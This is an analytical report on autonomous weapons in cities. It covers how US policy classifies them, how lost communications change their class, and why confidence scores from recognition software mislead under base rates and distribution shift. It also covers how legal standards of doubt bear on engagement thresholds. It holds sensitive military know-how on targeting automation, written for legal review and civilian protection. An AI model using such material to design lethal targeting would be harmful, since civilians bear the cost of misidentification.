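# Autonomous weapons in cities: confidence scores, permission to use lethal force, and lost communications

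## What these weapons do and who gives permission to fire

An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human action once a person has activated it. The US Navy has used one, the Phalanx, since 1980. It is a rapid-fire gun that can engage incoming missiles automatically. Recognition software is a more recent development. It can pick a vehicle out of a camera image and give the identification a confidence score between 0 and 1. With that software on board, a small drone can strike an object that no person chose.

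Sari (2026) notes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against targets such as enemy missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians, and expects AI to widen the range of both targets and places. Cities are among the hardest places to use these weapons. A reviewer judging a weapon for use in cities has to know which tasks its software performs and when a person gives it permission to kill.

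### The targeting sequence

Military doctrines divide an attack into steps under various names. This report uses five: find, identify, select, engage and assess. Ukraine's defence ministry calls much the same sequence a "kill chain", according to the Indian news magazine Outlook India.

Finding is noticing that something is there. A person can do it by watching a video feed, and software can do it by flagging heat, movement or shape. Identifying is working out what the thing is. Software does this by comparing the sensor readings with a target profile, the set of sensor features that marks a target for that weapon. Selecting is deciding to attack the object. A person can decide, or software can apply a rule to strike if the confidence score is above a set level, called the engagement threshold. Engaging is carrying out the attack. Many missiles have long used terminal guidance instead of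 a human operator for this step. Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target, with or without a communications link. Assessing is checking what the weapon hit. Software can compare images from before and after the attack, but a munition that blows itself up also destroys its camera, so another sensor has to supply the second image.

Software can therefore replace a person at any of the five steps, but only selection settles whether the weapon counts as autonomous. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, rank them, time the shot and home in, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous so long as an operator keeps the decision about which targets to engage. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for the US Congress, makes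 the same point: the definitions rest on the operator's role and hardly at all on technical sophistication. A landmine with nothing cleverer than a pressure plate meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, as Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out. (Mines fall outside the directive's scope all the same.)

Software has taken over less of the sequence from finding a target to striking it than the publicity suggests, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In Ukraine, a typical strike by one small piloted drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to engage. Automatic target recognition and help with navigation are routine there. The paper is not quite consistent about full autonomy. It says in one place that nobody has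 yet fielded a drone that does everything from finding to striking, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

The same paper identifies a real gap in the definition that reviewers should take seriously. Software at a command post, rather than on the munition, can fuse the sensor feeds and assign targets. A drone that strikes only the targets it is sent will then look semi-autonomous on the test range. Under the present wording, its classification depends on whether an operator really selects from the software's list or merely passes it along. CSIS would extend the definition to any software agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which seems too wide because it would include a good deal of ordinary planning software.

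### Three classes, and how a weapon moves between them

These definitions come from the directive's January 2023 text. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A supervised autonomous weapon, which the directive calls "operator-supervised", is one that a person watches and can stop before it does unacceptable damage. People often call these arrangements human in the loop, out of the loop and on the loop, respectively.

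Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on the term "specific target group", which means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a model of tank. A munition is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator sends it against the four tanks at the crossroads, but autonomous when the operator sends it against any tank of that model in the district. In *NOTEWORTHY*, his annotated edition of the directive, Scharre (2023) calls this the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. He led the drafting of the 2012 original.

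According to Outlook India, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The US directive's definition has the same core, and Lundgren and Wood treat the two as versions of one "standard view". The ICRC places more emphasis on how the weapons work, with sensors detecting characteristics such as heat, shape or speed and software matching them against a profile, while the directive places more on classifying weapons by what the operator does. As both definitions are worded, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. In 2026, a UN expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that closely follows the US one but adds engagement "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood doubt that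 this narrows the definition much, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill.

The US wording may change soon. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026 and review it every year after that. No new text seems to have come out by early December. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon in a letter that a hurried rewrite could weaken the limits on where a weapon operates and the requirement that operators can stop it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive over rewriting it from scratch.

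The three classes depend on a weapon's settings and radio link as well as its hardware, so a weapon can change class in flight. An operator several kilometres from a supervised autonomous weapon can stop it only by sending it a signal. If the link breaks, nobody can do that, and the weapon becomes an autonomous weapon without supervision, even though its software has not changed.

A semi-autonomous weapon stays semi-autonomous if its link breaks after the operator has selected the target, because terminal guidance carries it to the object that a person chose. If the link breaks before selection, its class depends on its lost-link behaviour, which is what the weapon is set to do in that event. A munition that flies home stays semi-autonomous, but one that keeps searching and strikes whatever fits its profile has become autonomous, perhaps without anyone at the launch site thinking of it that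 way. Resistance to jamming does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, since a drone can navigate a jammed area with its own cameras and still need a person to approve the target.

Under the directive, a supervised weapon must let operators terminate engagements "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure. Together, these passages suggest that a weapon that operators can stop only by radio may not qualify as supervised. The directive doesn't say this explicitly, so a legal reviewer would do well to ask the developer about it.

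### Two moments of permission

Lethal authority is a person's permission for a weapon to use deadly force under set conditions. The person can approve a specific target, such as a particular vehicle, for immediate attack. They can also activate the weapon against any target that fits a profile within a set area and period, such as any vehicle of a certain type on certain streets for the next forty minutes.

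Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that letting a weapon fire automatically is as much a human decision as firing it manually. His former Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons for 2023. When more threats approach a ship than a person can track, an operator switches the Phalanx gun to automatic. Horowitz places the human judgement in the decision to switch and in the command that authorised it. He also imagines a future air-to-air missile used where there are no communications. A commander has authorised force, an operator launches the missile, its seeker finds an aircraft, and nobody can recall the missile. He says existing radar-guided missiles already work in much the same way, with a less capable seeker. He would stop using the phrase human "in the loop" because it implies constant oversight that ordinary missiles never had.

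The directive's test is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match the commander's intentions. Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits in time and space.

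A hypothetical example shows how the two moments differ. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until there is a target. Suppose one is circling over a 4-square-kilometre district from which truck-mounted rocket launchers have been firing.

In the first case, an operator watches the video. At 14:00 she sees a truck-mounted launcher behind a warehouse, checks the yard for people, gets the commander's approval and marks the truck. The munition dives. Ten seconds before impact, a row of flats cuts the link, and terminal guidance steers the munition the rest of the way. Nobody can call off the attack after that, but the operator had looked at this particular truck and yard, and the commander had approved the attack, 30 seconds before impact.

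In the second case, the commander activates the same munition at 14:00 for forty minutes, against the profile "truck-mounted rocket launcher" anywhere in the district. He knows there are launchers in the area but not where they are. At 14:30 the camera detects a long truck carrying a rack of tubes, the confidence score exceeds the threshold, and the munition dives. The truck may be a launcher, or it may be a flatbed delivering drainpipes that was not even in the district at 14:00. The commander meant to target launchers, but he activated a rule that selects trucks by their shape and tubes. When the munition dives, the knowledge behind his decision is sixty times as old as the operator's was, and it includes nothing about this particular truck.

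A lost link can turn the first case into the second. If the link breaks at 13:59, before the operator has marked a target, and the munition is set to keep searching, the only permission for the attack at 14:30 is whatever was given at launch. Someone should decide beforehand whether the launch includes permission to attack.

Horowitz is right that a person decides in both cases. How much we can rely on the second decision depends on how well the profile picks out the targets the commander meant. The profile does this very well for a missile closing on a warship at sea. Horowitz concedes that the setting matters. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see autonomous weapons working without loss of accountability, and he counts an autonomous tank among the hardest things to build and test.

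Some real strikes are hard to classify as autonomous or semi-autonomous. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, operators directed the drone to the station, and onboard software then appears to have picked out the object to hit, probably propane tanks. The evidence is wreckage, including an Nvidia computer, and the judgement of Ukrainian officers and experts. Russia has confirmed nothing. Even if this account is accurate, the classification depends on what the operators chose. If they chose the station as their target, the software chose only the aim point, and the drone looks semi-autonomous under the US definitions. If they chose a place to search for targets, the drone was autonomous. An investigator would need the orders and the drone's settings to tell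 which, because the recovered hardware doesn't show what the operators chose.

US doctrine is at least starting to allow for more initiative by software. The military revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026, and a new chapter envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may well describe present practice, but the directive contains no such rule, and Horowitz confirms that the omission was deliberate.

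### The three legal duties

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to rifles. Three of its duties bear directly on the decision to fire:

- **Distinction:** direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** do not attack even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
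- **Precautions:** take the feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing the weapon and the hour with care, and calling off an attack when the facts turn out to be different.

A further rule for cases of doubt bears on where to set the threshold.

A target profile helps with distinction to some extent but not with proportionality, because a score of 0.95 for "rocket launcher" doesn't measure the risk to the family in the next doorway. The operator in the invented example could look at the yard and weigh the risk to whoever was in it. The commander who activates the munition for forty minutes has to weigh in advance the harm a strike might do anywhere in the district at any time in that period. He can do this honestly only if he limits the area and the period until his assessment would be much the same throughout. Precautions are difficult for a similar reason,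 since calling off an attack requires either a working communications link or software that can recognise the reason to stop. States disagree on whether the law requires a person to make these judgements for each attack.

### Why built-up areas are hard

Sari describes the targets typical to date as military objectives "by nature", because a warship, for example, is military whatever its crew is doing. Many lawful targets in a city are lawful only because of how someone is using them. A flat becomes a lawful target when fighters shoot from it, and so does a van when it carries their ammunition, though from the air it looks like any other van. Lawful targets are also few. If the invented district holds 3 launchers and 3,000 other vehicles, the software must leave a thousand vehicles alone for every one that the commander wants hit.

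In cities, buildings block the view, so a camera may have a truck in frame for two seconds between rooftops, at a steep angle, with the truck half under an awning and the people beside it hidden by a wall. An operator who decides whether to fire can wait for a better look or bring the munition round again, but software making that decision does so only if someone has set it to.

People also move, so a street that was empty when the commander looked at it can fill when a shift ends or a school closes. Outlook India lists civilians entering the area and changes in a person's status among the things that can go wrong between activation and strike. A fighter who has since surrendered, for example, is no longer a lawful target but may look much as he did before. Keeping the time between activation and strike short helps more here than accurate software does, because even if the software identifies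 a vehicle correctly, the strike may still be unlawful if other people have arrived next to it.

CSIS lists terrain and distance, alongside electronic warfare, among the things that can cut a drone's radio link to its operator, and in a city, buildings act as terrain. Concrete and steel weaken a signal and also reflect it, so that copies arrive late by longer paths and garble the message. Reflected satellite-navigation signals can also shift a weapon's calculated position by enough to matter when the boundary of its permitted area runs down the middle of a street. A munition that drops below the roofline can therefore lose its link without any enemy interference, in the last seconds before impact, when the operator has the closest view of the target and the best chance of seeing a reason to stop.

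## Reading a confidence score

In the invented example, the munition dived at 14:30 because its confidence score for "rocket launcher" exceeded the threshold. Suppose the score was 0.95. The commander would be right to read this as a 95% chance that the truck was a launcher if someone had checked the software on similar trucks in similar streets, with launchers about as common as they are here. Otherwise, the same score from the same software could mean a 16% chance, or 2%, and the commander could easily mistake it for 95%.

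### How software produces a score

Most recognition software is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values that developers set by training it on labelled pictures. For each object in view, the network gives every class on a fixed list a raw number called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into positive shares that add up to 1:

score for class k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

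Here z_k is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over all the classes on the list. If the list is launcher, flatbed lorry and bus, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the launcher's share is 0.94. This is the confidence score because it is the largest share.

Nothing in this arithmetic compares the score with how often the software has been right. The shares also have to add up to 1 across the list, so if a cement mixer drives past, the network must divide it among launcher, lorry and bus. (Some detectors score each class separately, which removes that particular problem but doesn't make the score a probability.)

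Training tends to push scores too high. It adjusts the network to reduce a penalty that is large when the correct class gets a low score. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed that a network can still reduce this penalty by raising its scores after it classifies nearly every training picture correctly. In one of their training runs, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. Larger networks tended to be more overconfident, although the team did not claim to have proved why. A supplier's evidence that a new version is more accurate is therefore not evidence that its scores are more trustworthy.

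### Measuring and repairing calibration

Software is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the identifications it scores at 0.9 are correct. To check this, testers run it on labelled pictures that were not in its training data and sort the identifications into bins by score. For each bin, they compare the average score with the share of identifications that were correct. A reliability diagram plots the average score along the bottom and the share correct up the side. The points lie on the diagonal if the software is calibrated and below it if the software is overconfident.

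Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

For each bin b, n_b is the number of identifications, a_b is the share that were right, and c_b is the average score. N is the total number of identifications. In an invented example, the software makes 1,000 identifications. It scores 600 of them at 0.95 on average, and 90% of those are right. It scores the other 400 at 0.70 on average, and 60% of those are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so the scores are off by seven percentage points on average.

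ECE averages error across all scores, but a munition strikes only on scores above its threshold. A reviewer therefore needs the error in the top bins for the target class, because a low overall ECE may come mostly from objects the munition would never attack. A low ECE also doesn't show that the software is useful. If one vehicle in a hundred is military, software that gives every vehicle a 0.01 chance of being military is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

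The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, the temperature, before softmax. With a temperature of 2, the logits in the example become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the launcher's score drops from 0.94 to 0.74. The classes stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. Testers pick the temperature that best fits a set of labelled pictures they held back. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues cut one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% this way. Isotonic regression, another common method, fits a rising, step-shaped curve from raw scores to corrected ones. Both methods assume that the pictures the software processes later come from the same source as those the testers held back.

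### The base rate

The base rate is the share of objects in view that are lawful targets. Suppose software correctly identifies 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones, and assume for now that every military vehicle is a lawful target.

On a city road with 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them military, the software flags an average of 9.5 military vehicles and 9.9 civilian ones, which is 1% of the 990 civilian vehicles. Only 9.5 of the 19.4 flags are right, or about 49%. Near a front line, where 50 of 100 vehicles are military, it flags an average of 47.5 military vehicles and 0.5 civilian ones, so about 99% of its flags are right. The software's error rates are the same in both places, but more of its flags are right near the front line because a larger share of the vehicles there are military.

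A calibrated score has the same weakness, because testers calibrate on a set of pictures with a base rate of its own. Suppose that half the objects in the set were targets and that the software was perfectly calibrated on it. Bayes' rule gives the correction for another place. It is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

1. A score of 0.95 means odds of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1.
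2. The odds in the test set were even before the software looked, so the picture itself multiplied them by 19.
3. Where one object in a hundred is a target, the odds before looking are 1 to 99.
4. Multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 99, which is a chance of 19/118, or about 16%.

In the invented district from the previous section, with 3 launchers among 3,000 other vehicles, the same score means about 2%.

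| Share of objects that are targets | Real chance when the score is 0.95 | Score needed for a real chance of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.994 |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 0.9995 |
| 3 in 3,003 | 2% | 0.99995 |

The last column should worry a reviewer more than the middle one. A developer can correct for the base rate on paper, but the correction then depends on the difference between a score of 0.999 and one of 0.99995, and very few test programmes have enough pictures to check scores to that precision.

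Somebody also has to estimate the base rate from intelligence about the district, and it varies by street and hour. It also depends on how the munition found the object. When an operator sends a munition to a yard where she has just seen a launcher, the base rate there is high, and a score of 0.95 is good reason to believe the object is a launcher. When the munition searches the whole district by itself, the base rate is much lower, and the same score is little reason to believe that the same truck is a launcher.

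Suppliers rarely state error rates in a way that shows this. Charles Trumbull, a law professor who used to advise the US State Department, gives a hypothetical case in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). A loitering munition identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Those two figures aren't enough to calculate how many buses it would hit. If it encountered 10 armoured vehicles and 100 school buses (invented numbers again), it would attack about ten of each.

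### What happens to calibration when conditions change

The Bayes correction assumes that only the mix of objects has changed, and that launchers and lorries look the same as they did in the test. In a city, they look different because of smoke, dust, steep camera angles, shadows between buildings and local makes of lorry that the developers never photographed. A difference between the conditions in training and in use is called distribution shift.

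In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift. They trained networks on clean photographs and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test pictures (16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each). On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the median ECE across the 80 versions was 0.10 without recalibration and 0.07 with temperature scaling. On the worst quarter of the versions, temperature scaling left an error of at least 0.13. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks, known as an ensemble, lowered the median to 0.03. In a smaller experiment, networks trained on handwritten digits still gave high confidence scores to pictures of entirely different things under most of the methods.

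Newer work on overhead imagery is less encouraging. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image-recognition networks, about half of them trained on satellite or aerial pictures. They kept each network fixed, trained a small final layer to sort images into classes, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five strengths. On clean images, the networks averaged about 84% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03 to 0.04. At the middle strength of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%. At the highest strength, with cloud over the whole image, accuracy was 15% and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across networks. Sensor noise did more damage than cloud, and motion blur did less, leaving accuracy at 66% at the middle strength.

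Accuracy was bound to fall under solid cloud, but the confidence scores fell less, and almost every network became overconfident. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images as it would be before deployment, did not help. Among the networks trained on overhead imagery, the average ECE at the middle strength of cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly, though this was a weaker test than the 2019 one because the five members shared one network and differed only in the final layer.

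Lehmann and colleagues also tried setting aside the least confident 10% of identifications, as a weapon would if it referred doubtful cases to a person. On clean images, this improved the accuracy of the rest. As the corruption grew stronger, the gain shrank to nothing, and for a few networks it turned negative. Referral by score works only if mistakes get low scores, and here many got high ones. These networks classified whole images, and the corruption was synthetic, so the figures don't transfer directly to a munition looking for trucks. Still, the way the scores failed is a good reason to distrust a design whose only safeguard is to ask a human when the system is unsure.

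Detectors built for city driving held up better. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested one detector that used cameras and one that used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It used a version of ECE made for detectors, counting a detection as right if it lay within two metres of a real object. Without repair, ten kinds of corruption at three strengths raised the average error from 8.6% to 13.0% for the camera detector and from 15.5% to 22.5% for the lidar one. Fitting isotonic regression separately for each class cut the camera detector's error to 3.0% on clean data and 7.4% under corruption, so the error still more than doubled when conditions changed. Under corruption, repairs that applied one correction to all classes were little better than no repair. The paper's text says this of standard repairs in general, but its results for class-by-class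 repair contradict it.

The team's own method measures how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles those it produced in training, and adjusts the confidence score accordingly. When the input was corrupted, this reduced the camera error only slightly, to 7.2%. It helped more when the team trained and calibrated the system in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The error there was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for ordinary isotonic regression, which is encouraging for anyone who has to move a system between cities. However, the team averaged its results over cut-off scores from 0.05 to 0.60. A weapon would presumably fire only on much higher scores, for which the study gives no separate figure.

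Shift can cause false alarms, but *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of earlier driving studies, concludes that it hurts a detector mainly by making it miss objects. The review also concludes that recalibration can repair the scores in fog while accuracy still falls. A munition that fails to detect a launcher wastes a flight, but if it relies on the same software to notice people beside the launcher, failing to detect them can kill them. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings, reports that scores can become too high or too low, that the error can differ by class and object size, and that recalibrating is difficult without labelled examples from the new setting.

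Choosing the software that is best calibrated in the supplier's test is not a reliable way to deal with these problems. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 networks by ECE on clean images and again under the middle strength of cloud. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *MVC-Bench* (2026) found similarly weak agreement in medical imaging when it ranked calibration methods before and after a change of setting. A test is informative only under conditions like those in which the weapon will operate. These shifts were all accidental, and an enemy who sets out to fool the sensors would probably do worse damage.

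### "None of the above"

Many objects in a city street belong to none of the classes a network is trained to recognize. Developers therefore add out-of-distribution detection, which gives each detected object a second score for how familiar it looks and rejects the unfamiliar ones. Some methods compute this score from the network's outputs, for example by treating an object as unknown if its highest class score is low. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of the object is from those of the training examples. The second approach looks more promising because the highest class score becomes unreliable when conditions differ from those in the training data.

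The usual measure of success is the false positive rate at 95%. Testers set the cut-off so that 95% of known objects pass as familiar, then measure the share of unknown objects that also pass. In a comparison in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), an older method called CSI let through 57% to 60% of the unknown objects, while VOS, the method the work proposes, let through a smaller share.

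Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, argue that this measure makes detectors look better than they are, because it counts only the objects a detector reports and leaves out unknown objects it misses. In one set of test pictures, a detector trained on driving scenes reported nothing in 59% of the images. Some pictures meant to contain only unknown objects also included people and dining tables, which the detectors had been trained to recognize. After cleaning up the test, the researchers found that unknown objects resembling a known class are easier to locate but also more likely to be mistaken for that class. A detector trained on cats and dogs, for example, is more likely to mislabel a fox than an object that resembles neither.

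For the munition over the invented district, this safeguard is worst at catching civilian objects that look like launchers, such as the flatbed carrying drainpipes. These are also the most dangerous objects to misidentify. The safeguard doesn't guarantee how many unknown objects it will catch. Setting the cut-off at 95% fixes the share of known objects that pass in conditions like those of the test, but the number of unknown objects that pass depends on what is in the street.

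### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee, which suppliers will probably mention. It replaces the single score with a set of possible classes. Testers run the network on labelled pictures it did not train on and record the score it gives the true class in each. If the true class scores at least 0.20 in 95% of them, the software then lists, for each new object, every class that scores 0.20 or more. A truck that scores 0.60 for launcher, 0.35 for flatbed and 0.05 for bus gets the set "launcher or flatbed". A cautious designer would let the munition strike only if the set contained "launcher" alone.

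The guarantee is that the set contains the true class about 95% of the time, however poor the network's raw scores are. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains that this requires the data to be exchangeable. Roughly, this means that if someone shuffled the test pictures together with the new ones, no statistic would show which were which. The method works when this condition holds. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), three versions of it all reached a 90% target in the median trial, but two needed noticeably larger sets, which for a weapon would mean more referrals.

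Even where the guarantee holds, it is only an average over all objects, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that it does not carry over to each subgroup. In the earlier example of a road with 10 military vehicles among 1,000, a 95% guarantee allows about 50 sets that leave out the true class. All 50 could be sets for civilian vehicles that contain only "military", which would make five wrong targets for every right one without breaking the guarantee. The same paper shows how errors add up when a designer combines two sets by keeping only the classes they share. If the sets from a camera and a heat sensor each leave out the true class at most 5% of the time, the combined set can leave it out up to 10% of the time.

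A city breaks exchangeability because objects there look different from those in the test pictures and occur in different proportions. The change in proportions alone is enough to void the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) changed the mix of classes by resampling an existing set of test images, and the prediction sets no longer contained the true class as often as promised. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) varied the mix of 26 subpopulations, and the standard method fell short of its coverage target in some mixtures. A worst-case version met the target in all of them, but its coverage was far above the target, which is safe but not very informative.

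Testers can correct for a new setting, but each method needs something that is hard to get in a battle. They can collect a new set of labelled pictures there, if someone can establish what each vehicle really was. They can also reweight the old pictures so that those most like the new setting count for more. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) sets out two conditions for reweighting. The weights must be correct, and the right label for a given picture must be the same as before. The second condition is plausible for the label "van", but it fails for "lawful target" when a militia starts moving its rockets in bakery vans, because the right label changes while the pictures look the same.

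### What a score leaves out

So far we have considered only what kind of object the software has detected. Suppose it gives a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99 for "pickup truck". If 4 of every 100 pickups in the district are carrying fighters, the chance that this one is a lawful target is still about 4%. Whether it is a lawful target depends on how people are using it, and better image recognition can help determine that only if the use is visible.

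The gap is wider for people. A fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is not a lawful target, and a civilian is a lawful target only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A score for "person with rifle" does not settle any of this. A wounded man lying beside his rifle may match the profile as well as a man lying down to shoot. Developers could train software to recognise raised hands or a white flag, but those scores would also need calibration and base rates, and it is hard to see where developers would get enough realistic pictures of people surrendering to a drone. The picture also may not show what someone intends or was doing a minute ago.

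The score also doesn't measure who else is nearby. Trumbull separates uncertainty about whether the weapon has identified its target correctly from uncertainty about when and where it will strike, which determines who is next to the target. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues similarly list target recognition and warhead size as sources of hazard, and put civilians close to the operation under a separate heading, exposure. The separation is useful because a commander can reduce exposure without changing the software. For his hypothetical munition, Trumbull suggests flying at night, when school buses are likely to be empty, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools and using a smaller warhead. The munition would still mistake one bus in ten for an armoured vehicle, but it would be much less likely to kill children. However,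 these measures depend on knowing local habits, and flying at night would not protect families being evacuated by bus at that time.

A designer can add a second detector that stops the weapon from firing if it finds people. This is worth having, but in a city a low score for "person" may mean either that a yard is empty or that the people in it are under an awning where the camera cannot see them.

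## Setting the threshold for lethal force

Before the munition flies over the hypothetical district, someone has to choose the confidence score above which it may attack. The law doesn't specify this threshold, which determines how much doubt about a target is acceptable.

### The legal rules on doubt

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that covers international armed conflicts. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that the enemy isn't using a house, school, place of worship or other normally civilian object for military action. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

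Read literally, Article 52(3) covers doubt about how an object is being used, such as whether fighters are using a house, but not doubt about what the object is, such as whether a truck is a launcher or a flatbed carrying drainpipes. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the second kind of doubt can rule out an attack too. They also point out that armed forces have always attacked some targets despite some doubt, so the articles can't mean that the slightest doubt rules out an attack.

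The diplomats who negotiated the protocol between 1974 and 1977 did not specify how much doubt rules out an attack. They rejected a Belgian and British proposal to presume that a person was a civilian until there were reasonable grounds to think he was about to commit a hostile act. They also rejected an absolute duty to ensure that targets are military, and instead required attackers to do everything "feasible" to verify that they are.

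*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) surveys the different standards that armed forces have since adopted to fill the gap. Britain gives people the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Under the ICRC's much stricter commentary on the protocol, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, a standard that most military lawyers consider unrealistic. Only Norway's standard translates directly into a numerical threshold, a probability above 0.5.

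The United States never joined the protocol. Lieber Institute's *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023) recalls that the Pentagon's original *Law of War Manual* of 2015 denied any presumption of civilian status in customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Since the manual was revised in 2023, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. The revised manual also has a new section on verification, and the first precaution it lists is to review how accurate and reliable the information is. When it announced the change, the Department of Defense stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. No later revision seems to have come out.

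Commentators disagree about how much the new wording changed. Lieber Institute's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* suggests that the drafters may have chosen the word "presumption" only to restate the old instruction to act in good faith on the available information. An article in Lawfare notes that a US Army legal handbook had expressly rejected a legal presumption for objects. Even so, a weapon whose software treated every vehicle in a combat zone as hostile unless it recognised a civilian model would be very hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, because it would start from the opposite presumption.

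### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

Governments often set stricter standards than the law requires, usually through policy or rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes rules of engagement as official directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force.

US troops in Afghanistan and Iraq had to make a "positive identification" before attacking, which meant reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military one. In 2013, the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, both about the target's identity and, separately, that no non-combatants would be killed or injured. Schmitt and Schauss treat both standards as policy rather than as evidence of what the law requires.

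Neither "reasonable certainty" nor "near certainty" has a numerical definition. A developer who writes 0.95 into the software for the first and 0.99 for the second is making a policy decision that perhaps no official has seen.

A government can also relax a policy without changing the law. In early 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that President Trump had let him repeal restrictions on air strikes and raids abroad. According to The Hill, the directive also let US forces attack a wider range of people than earlier policy, which had focused on the leaders of terrorist organisations. A reviewer who approved a threshold because it matched a policy standard should therefore reassess it whenever the policy changes.

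### The case against a single level of certainty

Schmitt, who teaches at the US Naval War College, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, think no single level of certainty makes an attack lawful. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They draw on the rule of proportionality, under which a large military advantage can justify more harm to civilians than a small one. They also cite ICRC guidance that how much doubt is acceptable depends on the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistake would cause.

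They express the idea as an inequality:

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH

V_DE is the value of the effect the attacker wants, and P_DE is the probability of achieving it. V_UH is the weight given to the harm if the target turns out to be a protected person or object, and P_UH is the probability of that harm. Under this approach, the attack is lawful when the left side is larger.

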